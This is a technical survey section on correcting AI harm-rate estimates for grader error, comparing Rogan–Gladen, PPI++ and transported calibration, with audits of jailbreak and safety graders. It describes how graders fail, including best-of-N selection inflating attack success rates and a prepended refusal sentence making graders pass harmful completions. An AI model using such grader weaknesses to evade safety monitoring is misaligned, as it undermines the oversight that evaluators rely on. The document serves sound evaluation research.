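If reviewers label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, all the methods in this section give estimates centred on the true harm rate, at least in large samples. So does Rogan–Gladen if its error rates come from the same labels. The choice then depends on precision, and PPI++ or a grouped sample gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen.

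Often the labels are older than the model. Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan–Gladen on these grounds. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators tend to collect them once and reuse them, while new outputs arrive in batches with different true rates. The methods then depend on different quantities staying the same:

- Human labels alone require the same harm rate in both sets of outputs.
- Plain PPI requires the same average error, which is false alarms minus misses as a share of all outputs.
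- The calibration curve requires the same harmful share among flagged outputs and the same share among passed ones.
- Rogan–Gladen requires the same sensitivity and specificity.

A change in the harm rate generally violates the first three conditions even if the grader behaves exactly as before. When the rate rises, the grader has more chances to miss a harmful output and fewer chances to raise a false alarm, so its average error changes. A flagged output also becomes more likely to be harmful.

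Suppose the labels come from an older model with a harm rate of 15%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both models. For a given λ, the corrected rate for the new model is wrong by

(1 − λJ)(θold − θnew)

This is zero only when λ = 1/J, the Rogan–Gladen value. PPI++ gets its precision from a smaller λ, which leaves the estimate closer to the old model's harm rate.

The next table compares this case with the earlier one in which both models have a 5% harm rate but the false alarm rate is 5% on the labelled model's outputs and 8% on the new model's. The true harm rate is 5% in both columns. The efficient estimator uses 400 old labels and 10,000 new grades.

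| Estimate | Old labels have a 15% harm rate | New outputs have an 8% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Efficient estimator | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Plain PPI | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.0% | 8.4% |

The methods rank in opposite order in the two columns. Rogan–Gladen relies most heavily on the grades, so it adapts fully to a new harm rate but has the largest error when the grader behaves differently. The estimate from human labels alone is correct in the second column only because the two models happen to have the same harm rate.

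Lee and colleagues defend the assumption of fixed error rates on the grounds that evaluators use the same grader and prompt for both sets of outputs. This rules out changes in the grader, but not in the style of the outputs. Evaluators can't tell from old labels whether a new style has changed the error rates, but a labelled random sample of the new model's outputs would include the grader's new mistakes.

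## Grader errors that depend on the outputs evaluated

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that a grader's error rates are the same on the validation sample as on the outputs under evaluation. This assumption can fail because the grader's errors depend on the outputs it grades. Such errors are usually called "correlated", a term that covers correlation with four different things, each of which invalidates a different formula.

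### Four kinds of correlation

A yes/no grader's errors are always correlated with the true label, so the attenuation formula for classical error does not apply. Neither does the rule that errors in an outcome reduce precision without causing bias. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works because it uses separate error rates for harmful and harmless outputs.

A grader's errors can depend on features of the output. For example, it may raise more false alarms on long answers than on short ones. Its sensitivity and specificity are then averages over a particular mix of outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction fails if the validation sample has a different mix, and so do regressions of the flags on the feature itself. A matching mix removes the problem for an overall harm rate. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) simulated five patterns of misclassification in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification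 Matter for Estimating Prevalence?* They concluded that if the validation data are a simple random sample of the target population, a single pair of error rates gives little bias even when the true rates vary with a covariate.

Epidemiologists call error differential when error rates, given the true label, differ between the groups being compared, which here are models or test conditions. Differential error breaks the rule that the gap in flag rates is J times the gap in harm rates. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging prevalence studies of workplace risks, explains why differential error matters most for comparisons. Error rates that are equal across groups are enough to bias a single prevalence estimate, but they nearly always shrink a comparison towards zero, whereas differential error can push it in either direction.

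Outputs are correlated when a mistake on one makes a mistake on another more likely, for example because both respond to the same confusing prompt. This correlation does not change the average flag rate, but it makes the standard error formula for independent outputs invalid. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two flags on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises from 0.29 to 0.56 percentage points. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Tests that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference in 19% of simulations, compared with 3.5% for tests that grouped tasks by repository.

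### How differential error distorts a comparison

Let b be a model's signed error, p − θ, which equals false alarms minus misses. Writing p = θ + b for each of two models and subtracting gives the error in their comparison:

(pB − pA) − (θB − θA) = bB − bA

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) uses this identity to compare prompts, such as a neutral request to reconsider an answer and one insisting that an invented film exists. The measured gap is right whenever the two signed errors are equal, however large they are. A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets of outputs can still have unequal signed errors, because the rates of false alarms and misses among all outputs also depend on the harm rate. In the earlier comparison of models with harm rates of 15% and 5%, the signed errors were 2.75 and 4.25 points, so the 10-point gap was measured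 as 8.5 points.

Suppose models A and B both have a harm rate of 5%. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90 on both, but its specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.90 on B.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Flag rate | 9.25% | 14% | 4.75 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 5% | 10.6% | 5.6 |

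With 10,000 independent outputs from each model, the gap in flag rates has a standard error of 0.45 points, so the false gap is about ten standard errors wide. The grader's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since the grader agrees with the reference label on 92% of the pooled outputs. If B were the safer model, with a harm rate of 3%, its flag rate would still be 12.4%, and A would wrongly appear safer.

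A false gap can also arise when a grading pipeline uses simple rules to label the clear cases and a language model to label the rest. Crayton shows that the pipeline's signed error is then the average of the two parts' signed errors, weighted by the share of outputs each part labels. Suppose the signed error is 3 points on outputs labeled by the rules and 13 points on outputs labeled by the language model. If the language model labels 10% of A's outputs and 40% of B's, the pipeline's signed error is 4 points for A and 7 points for B. This creates a false gap of 3 points, even though each part has the same signed error for both models.

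### Correcting one model with another's error rates

Transported calibration means estimating error rates on one model's outputs and using them to correct another's. To see what it does to B's harm rate, let δ (delta) be the part of B's flag rate that A's error rates leave unexplained:

δ = θB(SeB − SeA) + (1 − θB)(SpA − SpB)

B's flag rate is then

pB = (1 − SpA) + JA·θB + δ

The correction subtracts 1 − SpA and divides by JA, which gives

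θB + δ/JA

The correction therefore divides the differential component by J along with everything else. Li (2026) derives this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* for a new version of an agent and its predecessor, and Fiedler derives it for two models that share a validation sample. In the example, δ is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 points, and dividing by 0.85 gives the false gap of 5.6 points. With a J of 0.30, the same δ would produce a false gap of almost 16 points.

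Without correction, the error in the comparison is δ − (1 − J)(θB − θA), where J is A's and θB − θA is the true gap. Correction removes the second term, the usual shrinkage, but enlarges δ, so it can make the comparison better or worse. If δ and the true gap have opposite signs, correction reduces the error only when the raw comparison already points in the right direction. If they have the same sign, the two error terms partly cancel in the raw comparison. For a grader with a J of 0.85, correction then helps only if the true gap is more than 14.5 times δ. Transported calibration is therefore most likely to make a comparison worse when the true gap is small.

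If the raw harm rates rank two models in the wrong order, the correction can't fix the ranking when it uses the same error rates for both. The specificity estimates cancel, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J and has the same sign. Including the uncertainty in J increases the standard error but doesn't solve the problem. With labels for 400 randomly chosen outputs from A, Fiedler's variance formula, which includes that uncertainty, gives the corrected gap a standard error of 0.70 points. The 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 7.0 points, although the true gap is zero.

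Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models, but notes that a small difference is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both. When harm is rare, evaluators should also check specificity separately, because it affects the flag rate far more than sensitivity does. Suppose the grader's sensitivity on B were 0.95 and its specificity 0.90. J would be 0.85 for both models, but correcting B's flag rate with A's error rates would give an estimated harm rate of 10.9%.

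### Where a difference in error rates comes from

A grader can have different error rates on two models even if it treats their answers to any given prompt alike. Li separates two conditions, neither of which implies the other. Error rates are equal given the task if, for every prompt and true label, the grader is as likely to flag one model's answer as the other's. They are equal on average if the grader has the same overall sensitivity and specificity on both models.

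Suppose the grader catches 98% of harmful answers to direct requests and 58% of harmful answers to disguised ones, whichever model wrote them. If 80% of model A's harmful answers respond to direct requests and 80% of model B's respond to disguised ones, the grader's overall sensitivity is 0.90 on A and 0.66 on B. If both models have a harm rate of 5% and the grader's specificity is the same on both, B's flag rate is 1.2 percentage points lower than A's.

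For the opposite case, suppose half the prompts are in English and half in Spanish. The grader wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless English answers and 8% of its harmless Spanish answers. For B, the rates are 8% in English and 2% in Spanish. If harm is equally common in both languages, specificity is 0.95 for both models and the overall comparison is fair. But on the English prompts alone, B appears 5.7 points more harmful than an equally harmful A. An evaluator who found equal average error rates on the mixed prompts could not rely on them for an English test.

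Even if the grader's error rates on each prompt are the same for both models, the difference in flag rates can have the wrong sign. The false alarm rates cancel, and, as Li shows, the difference then depends only on the prompts where exactly one model gives a harmful answer and on the grader's J for those prompts. Suppose a new version of A answers the same 10,000 prompts. It fixes 300 harmful answers and introduces 200 new ones, so its harm rate falls from 5% to 4%. If J averages 0.5 on the prompts with fixed answers and 0.9 on those with new harm, the fixes remove 150 expected flags and the new harmful answers add 180, so the new version looks slightly worse.

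Differences of this kind cannot explain the gap in specificity between A and B if both answer the same prompts. At a harm rate of 5%, nearly all of each model's answers are harmless, so both models' harmless answers come from almost the same prompts. If the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across prompts but was the same for both models on each prompt, their average specificities could differ by at most about one point, so a five-point difference must come mainly from the answers themselves.

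A grader's error rates can differ between models even if it doesn't know which model wrote an answer. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of short harmless answers and 13% of long ones. If 80% of A's harmless answers are short but only 30% of B's are, specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.90 on B. Ameur and colleagues assume a grader that responds only to an output's features and its true label, and derive the same δ/J bias. They also show that the change in sensitivity equals the covariance, over the harmful validation outputs, between the grader's accuracy on a type of output and how much more common that type is for the new model. The same holds for specificity among harmless outputs. A change in style therefore affects sensitivity or specificity only if the grader's accuracy varies with the features that changed.

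Ameur and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on a partly synthetic benchmark of four agents, using the exact average error rates for the calibration outputs. The correction's bias still reached 24.5 points, and its nominal 95% intervals covered the true rates only 1.6% of the time.

Old labels may be enough if the evaluator has recorded the feature that affects the grader's errors. The supplement to the Rogan–Gladen review by Edwards and colleagues describes how to correct the estimate within each group of outputs and then average the results. If half of B's harmful answers are short and half are long, and the grader catches 90% of each kind, it catches 90% of B's harmful answers overall.

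| B's answers | Share of outputs | Flag rate | False alarm rate from A | J from A | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 31% | 10.0% | 3% | 0.87 | 8.1% |
| Long | 69% | 15.8% | 13% | 0.77 | 3.6% |

Weighting the corrected rates by the groups' shares gives the true harm rate of 5%.

This requires A's validation sample to contain both harmful and harmless outputs in every group, which is hard when several features matter. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use. With 600 labels, the combinations that had at least five harmful and five harmless labelled outputs covered 21% of the new agent's outputs, and the corrected rate was wrong by 18.8 points on average. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80% and the average error was 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's outputs reduced the error to about 2 points. Chen and colleagues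 list error rates that vary with an output's features or difficulty as a key direction for further work on corrected estimators.

When the validation sample lacks some kind of output, the old labels can only bound the harm rate. If 10% of B's outputs are in a new language, the harm rate among those outputs could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The estimate of B's overall harm rate then becomes a range ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for a rate near 5%.

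### When any flag counts as a success

Grader errors have the largest effect when the grader is also used to select which output counts. Some jailbreak tests draw N answers to each request and count the request as a success if the grader flags any of them. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) describe this as a common definition of the attack success rate and warn that selecting among many responses can amplify false positives.

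Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, and the grader flags each harmless one independently 5% of the time. The false success rate is the chance of at least one flag among N answers, 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 5% for one answer, 40% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A method that draws ten answers per request would therefore appear 35 percentage points more effective than one that draws a single answer, although neither produces any harm. The grader's error rates per answer are the same for both methods, but the selection rule alone creates differential error per request, with a specificity of 0.60 for the ten-answer method and 0.95 for the single-answer method.

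False alarms on answers to the same request are rarely independent. If a request uses alarming words, the grader may flag many harmless answers to it and few answers to other requests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) models this by drawing each task's false-positive rate from a beta distribution. The next table uses the same model for harmless answers, keeping the average false alarm rate at 5%. The correlation in the table is between false alarms on two answers to the same request.

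| False alarms on the same request | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Correlation 0.09 | 5% | 31% | 71% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Correlation slows the accumulation because repeated false alarms fall on requests the evaluator has already counted as successes. It therefore makes this rate less biased, even though it makes an average flag rate less precise. An evaluator who labels one answer per request in an audit would find a 5% false alarm rate in every row, and so could not tell which row applies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the complete procedure, including selection and aggregation.

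Grading the same answer several times and taking the majority does not reliably correct grader errors, because it reduces occasional errors but makes frequent ones more frequent. If the grader flags a harmless answer on 30% of calls, a majority of three calls flags it 22% of the time. If it flags the answer on 70% of calls, the majority flags it 78% of the time. Voting across different graders can also fail, because they can make the same mistakes.

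The share of flags that are false tends to rise with the number of attempts. Suppose half of all requests never produce a harmful answer, and each answer to the other half has a 10% chance of being harmful. With the grader from the worked example, false successes make up 51% of the requests first flagged on attempt 1, 64% on attempt 10 and 98% on attempt 50. By attempt 50, most requests that can produce harm have already been flagged, so those that remain are mostly ones that can't. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) gives the same explanation for false positives in code generation, where a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that in mathematical reasoning, among tasks whose first accepted answer comes at attempt N, the expected share of false positives rises strictly with N.

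One way to correct a success rate is to multiply it by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), this moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to last place. Precision measured on first attempts would be too high for flags that appear on the fiftieth attempt, so it has to be measured on the flags that the test counts. The paper also finds that collecting several flagged answers per request is more reliable than stopping at the first.

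### Which labels restore which premise

Using grader error rates measured on A's outputs to correct B's harm rate requires several separate assumptions. When one fails, correcting the problem sometimes takes much less work than collecting a new validation sample.

| Premise | How it can fail | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" means the same for A and B | One test condition permits answers that the other forbids | One definition for both, and new reference labels under it |
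| The grader is the same | A new grader model, prompt or cut-off | New grades for the old labelled outputs |
| The validation sample represents A's harmful and harmless outputs | Reviewers chose blatant or difficult cases | Weights if the selection probabilities are known, otherwise labels for a random sample of A's outputs |
| The validation sample covers the kinds of output that B produces | B answers in a new language or format | Labels for B's outputs of that kind |
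| Given the true label and the recorded features, A and B have the same error rates | B's style differs in ways that nobody recorded | Labels for a random sample of B's outputs |
| Both samples use the same selection rule | The test counts any flag among N answers | Labels for all N answers to a random sample of requests |
| The standard error allows for related outputs | Several answers share a prompt | A calculation by prompt, and labels from more prompts if it is too imprecise |

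Only the second premise is easy to monitor without new human labels. Some evaluators regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs. Li points out that this can detect a change in the grader but not errors caused by a new model's outputs, because those outputs are not in the set.

The hardest assumption to defend in advance is that the grader's error rates are equal for A and B. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification* (2008), a brief report in an epidemiology journal, advises against assuming exactly equal error rates unless they follow logically from the facts of the situation. Hiding the model's name from the grader does not guarantee equal rates, because the answers can still differ in length, wording or format.

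Testing whether A's error rates apply to B takes more labels than evaluators might expect. Suppose reviewers label 210 random outputs from each model, about 200 of them harmless. The difference between the two estimated specificities has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a test at the 5% level would detect the true five-point difference only about half the time. With PPI++, evaluators could instead combine the same 210 labels from B with 10,000 other grades and estimate B's harm rate directly, with a standard error of 1.3 points. This estimate would be precise enough to show that the transported estimate of 10.6% is far too high, and it would not require A's error rates to apply to B.

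## What audits of graders have found

An audit compares a grader's labels with reference labels for the same outputs to measure how often the grader errs and whether its error rates vary. Recent audits have found some graders with a Youden's J above 0.8 and others with a J close to zero. Several also found that error rates differed between models or prompts. How much an audit can establish depends on which outputs the researchers labelled and where the reference labels came from.

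### Labels for flagged answers only

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues tested safety graders on answers to jailbreak attempts. They used five attack methods with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. StrongREJECT, a model trained to score harmfulness from 0 to 1, graded every answer, and people labelled 6,642 answers that scored above 0.5. The labellers counted an answer as harmful if it complied at least partly, even if its instructions would not have worked.

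The researchers labelled 1,437 of the answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% because it swaps the harmful and harmless percentages.) Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were false alarms. That share depends on how many answers the researchers labelled from each attack and model, so it is not an estimate for any one of them.

The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the labelled answers, chosen so that half the answers for each combination of attack and model were harmful. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On a sample that is half harmful, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so an accuracy of 57% means a J of only 0.14. Accuracy also varied with the model being graded. On answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the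 time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

A different cut-off would not have helped much. One grader, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

These results apply only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This selection removed most refusals, which nearly any grader labels correctly, so the task was much harder than grading a complete evaluation. In an extreme case, a second grader could give exactly the same labels as the one in the worked example. Its J would be 0.85 over all 10,000 outputs but zero among the 925 that the first grader flagged, because it would flag all of them too. The audit is good evidence that the four graders add little information once StrongREJECT has flagged an answer, but not that they are close to guessing on jailbreak evaluations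 as a whole.

The audit also cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it judged harmless. The data measure only precision, which the researchers use to correct attack success rates. The paper plots the corrected rates but does not state them in the text. With the correction, Best-of-N, an attack that draws up to 10,000 answers per request, falls from first place to last.

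For a rate per output, multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but does not add the harmful outputs the grader missed, so in the worked example it gives only the lower bound of 4.5%.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) adapts the correction to tests in which one harmful answer is enough for success. Its researchers also labelled only flagged answers. If a request has K flagged answers and the precision is v, they put the chance that at least one is truly harmful at

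1 − (1 − v)ᴷ

With a precision of 22% and ten flagged answers to a request, the chance that at least one flag is correct is 92%. This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes on the same request are independent. If the flags on a request were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be only 22%, and the corrected success rate would be far too high.

### Four graders on the same completions

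An audit needs labels for outputs that the grader passed in order to measure missed harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* includes these because three people labelled each of its 596 completions, which come from HarmBench's validation set. The paper takes the majority label as correct and compares four graders against it. One is the HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained for this task, and the other three are small chat models given a short instruction to label harm.

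The published precision, recall (sensitivity) and accuracy imply that 270 of the completions, or 45.3%, were harmful. The other columns of the table follow from those figures.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Specificity | J | Flag rate | Flag rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
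| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The same completions would have a reported harm rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the grader. The paper recommends publishing success rates multiplied by the grader's precision alongside the raw rates, and notes that this doesn't correct for low recall. The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier because it misses few harmful completions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction slightly lowers an estimate that was already far too low.

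Precision also depends on how common harm is, so an evaluator can't apply the precision measured on this dataset to one with a different harm rate. If only 5% of outputs were harmful and the HarmBench classifier kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 20% of all outputs, and its precision would fall from 0.835 to 0.24.

The comparison favors the classifier, because HarmBench's developers built the dataset to validate it, while the chat models had at most about 7 billion parameters and used untuned prompts. Larger graders may well miss fewer harmful completions. But the results do show that high precision does not imply high recall, since the grader with the highest precision missed 83% of the harmful completions.

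The researchers also added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful completions, leaving them otherwise unchanged. This turned between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct flags into passes, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. If every harmful answer began that way, Phi-3.5-mini's sensitivity would fall from 0.65 to about 0.40, assuming none of its misses became flags. A model that habitually apologises before it complies would then look safer than an equally harmful model that doesn't. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) similarly found that changes such as the style of the output raised the share of harmful outputs that safety graders missed by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

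### One scorer, six prompts

Crayton asked whether high overall accuracy is enough to justify comparing prompts. Six models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported factual claim. In a balanced audit of 288 responses, 48 per condition, the scorer's F1 was 0.916. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect scorer has an F1 of 1.

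Across the six prompts included in that figure, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 of 21). These counts are small, so chance could account for much of the difference. A test did not reject the hypothesis that all six rates are equal (p = 0.105). Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 negative responses per prompt.

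A second audit gives stronger evidence because it measures the error in the comparison directly. It covers 300 model-question pairs, each with responses to the same four follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer found 9.3 points more unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. According to the reference labels, the gap was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8. The scorer overstated the gap by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

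The same scorer did better on other comparisons. One gap fell from 11.3 points to 7.0, and another hardly changed, from −16.3 to −16.7. An evaluator could not have distinguished these cases from the F1 alone.

Crayton also applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 11.3-point gap, with separate error rates for each prompt. The corrected gap was 3.2 points. Its interval was wide, from −14.6 to 19.7, because each prompt had only 48 calibration responses. The reference labels for the 300 pairs gave a much narrower interval, from 2.1 to 11.8.

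A language model, Mistral Large 3, produced the reference labels, and no person checked them. A second model, MiniMax M3, disagreed with those labels on 4.75% of the 1,200 responses. The audit can therefore show that the scorer and the reference model disagree more on some comparisons than on others, but not which of them is right. The 2.3-point gap is especially fragile because changing 7 of its 600 labels could remove it.

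Crayton's data also include a separate sample of 550 responses that deliberately over-represents difficult cases, on which the scorer's F1 was only 0.669. Both figures are correct, but only the balanced sample gives an estimate of average performance across the six conditions.

### Shared calibration on exam questions

Two other audits directly test what happens when evaluators measure a grader's error rates on one model's outputs and use them to correct the results for another model. The graders in both audits judge whether answers are correct, not whether they are harmful, so the sizes of the errors found may not apply to harm graders.

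Fiedler began with simulations in which the second model's true accuracy was 5 points higher than the first's. In one set, the grader's J was 0.05 higher on the second model. Rogan–Gladen intervals with shared error rates covered the true gap too rarely even when J was moderate, and their coverage worsened as J fell. In another set, J was 0.3 on the first model and up to 0.6 on the second. When it reached 0.6, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw grades. PPI++ with labels for both models stayed close to its nominal coverage throughout the first set and was comparatively stable in the second.

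A difference of 0.05 in J between two models can cause an equally large bias in the corrected estimate. Suppose J is 0.3 on the first model, and both sensitivity and specificity are 0.025 higher on the second, which answers 80% of questions correctly. The second model's flag rate is then 1.5 percentage points higher than the first model's error rates would predict. Correcting it with those error rates divides this excess by 0.3, which gives a bias of 5 percentage points.

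Fiedler then used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. The graders judged each model's reasoning without seeing its final answer. The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 12B minus that of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only.

| Estimate | Biology (95% interval) | Mathematics (95% interval) |
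|---|---|---|
| True gap | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, labels for both models | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw grades put Qwen ahead with high confidence, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap, and its interval narrowly excluded the true value. All the estimates for a subject used the same random split of questions into labelled and unlabelled ones, so an unlucky split may partly explain these results.

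In biology, both of Fiedler's diagnostics, J for each model and the difference between the models' J values, clearly indicated a problem. Mistral's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference, 0.13 to 0.46, excluded zero.

In mathematics, the difference in J was much weaker evidence against a shared correction. J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still produced a significant gap where there was almost none. Checking sensitivity separately would have helped, because it was 6.0 points lower on Gemma's answers (interval 2.1 to 9.9). But with Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the intervals for the differences in J, sensitivity and specificity all included zero, and the shared correction still gave a gap of −5.7 points (interval −10.6 to −1.0). These checks can rule out a shared correction, but with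 a few hundred labels they can't show that one is safe.

### New versions of coding agents

Li studied a common decision in software development, whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. The main dataset contains patches that 35 publicly released coding agents wrote for 250 software issues. Running each project's tests shows whether a patch works. Three language models judged the patches without running any code. Li chose 20 pairs of successive agent versions in advance, which gave 60 comparisons across the three models.

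The judges often accepted patches that failed the tests. The strictest judge, GPT-6 Sol, had false acceptance rates ranging from 2% to 69% depending on the agent, and the rate was at least 40% for half of the agents. On the same issues, judges tended to accept failed patches from stronger agents more often than those from weaker ones. The average rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its relative rate of false acceptance was 0.82. Eight configurations of a different agent framework later showed the same association.

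In 32 of the 60 comparisons, Li detected an error that the judge's overall accuracy could not explain. Simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the version met the same criterion in about 1% of comparisons. The average absolute error in the measured gap was 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised this average to 19.5 points and increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons.

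Differential error accounts for only part of the increase. The judges had median J values between 0.19 and 0.38 on these pairs, so the correction also greatly magnified sampling noise. To separate the two effects, Li applied the same correction to simulated judges without differential error. It raised their average error by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also varied between judges. For Claude Opus 5.5, which stopped returning verdicts before it had judged every patch, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

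The uncorrected comparisons were less misleading. Their conclusions differed from those of the tests in 11 of 60 cases, usually because the judge's interval showed an improvement where the tests were inconclusive. None showed a significant decline where the tests showed a significant improvement. Their nominal 95% intervals covered the measured gap 80% of the time.

Some of the false acceptances may be due to errors in the tests. A separate model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 175 failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, and disputed the test result for 23% of them. Adjusting for these disputes lowered the false acceptance rates by two to four percentage points and barely changed their association with the agents' ability.

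A smaller part of the study shows how a difference in definitions can look like differential error. An automatic check of the final database found that GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a customer-service agent handling retail requests, but GPT-6 Sol's grades put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy forbade agents to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, which Claude did in every conversation and GPT-4o did much less often. The database check ignored that rule, but almost a third of GPT-6 Sol's rejections of Claude conversations that had passed the check cited it. More labels would measure this discrepancy precisely, but someone would still have to decide whether breaking the rule counts as failure.

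### How evaluators report grader error

A report that gives only a grader's overall accuracy does not show any of these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely assess a grader separately for each model under test, and even more rarely publish the results. They note that a grader's accuracy can also differ between attack methods. Some attacks append nonsense strings to a request, which may make a model more likely to produce the kind of confused answer that graders mistake for harm.

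*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is an exception. It reports its grader's false-positive and false-negative rates by model and by area of harm, with 95% intervals, based on 600 human labels. It calls these rates preliminary, which fits the small number of labels behind each one. If the labels were split equally among ten models and half the responses were harmless, each model's false-positive rate would be based on 30 responses. Three false positives among 30 would give an estimate of 10% with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 26%, which is too wide to detect the five-point differences that matter when harm is rare.

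*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) publishes overall error rates for its ensemble of graders, which rated 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as harmful. Its developers tuned the ensemble to miss little harm and accepted more false alarms as a result. If those rates hold for a given model, the benchmark overstates its harm rate unless about 70% or more of its responses are harmful. If they hold for two models, J is about 0.46 for both, and a true 10-point gap between them appears as 4.6 points. The report warns against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise estimates. It compares each system with a fixed reference to remove some of the error that systems share, but notes that errors may differ between systems and attacks and so may not cancel.

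Published error rates can mislead when their denominators are unclear. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its grader against expert labels for 270 responses and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. Both are shares of all 270 responses (10 false positives and 26 false negatives), whereas the standard rates divide false positives by the number of harmless responses and false negatives by the number of harmful ones. The grader's precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 responses were harmful and 75 harmless, so it missed about 13% of the harmful responses and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. Rogan–Gladen needs these 13% rates, but plain PPI needs the published ones. It adds the difference between them to the flag rate, which understates harm by about 5.9 percentage points if the 270 responses are representative.

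A grader's agreement with people should also be compared with how well people agree with each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbot replies were in mental-health conversations. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with an individual clinician's ratings, higher than the correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply. If each rating is a shared judgement plus independent noise, the grader's correlation with the shared judgement is 0.49 divided by the square root of 0.41, or about 0.77. This calculation fails if the clinicians disagree because they have different standards. It also doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity, so it can't be used to correct a harm rate.

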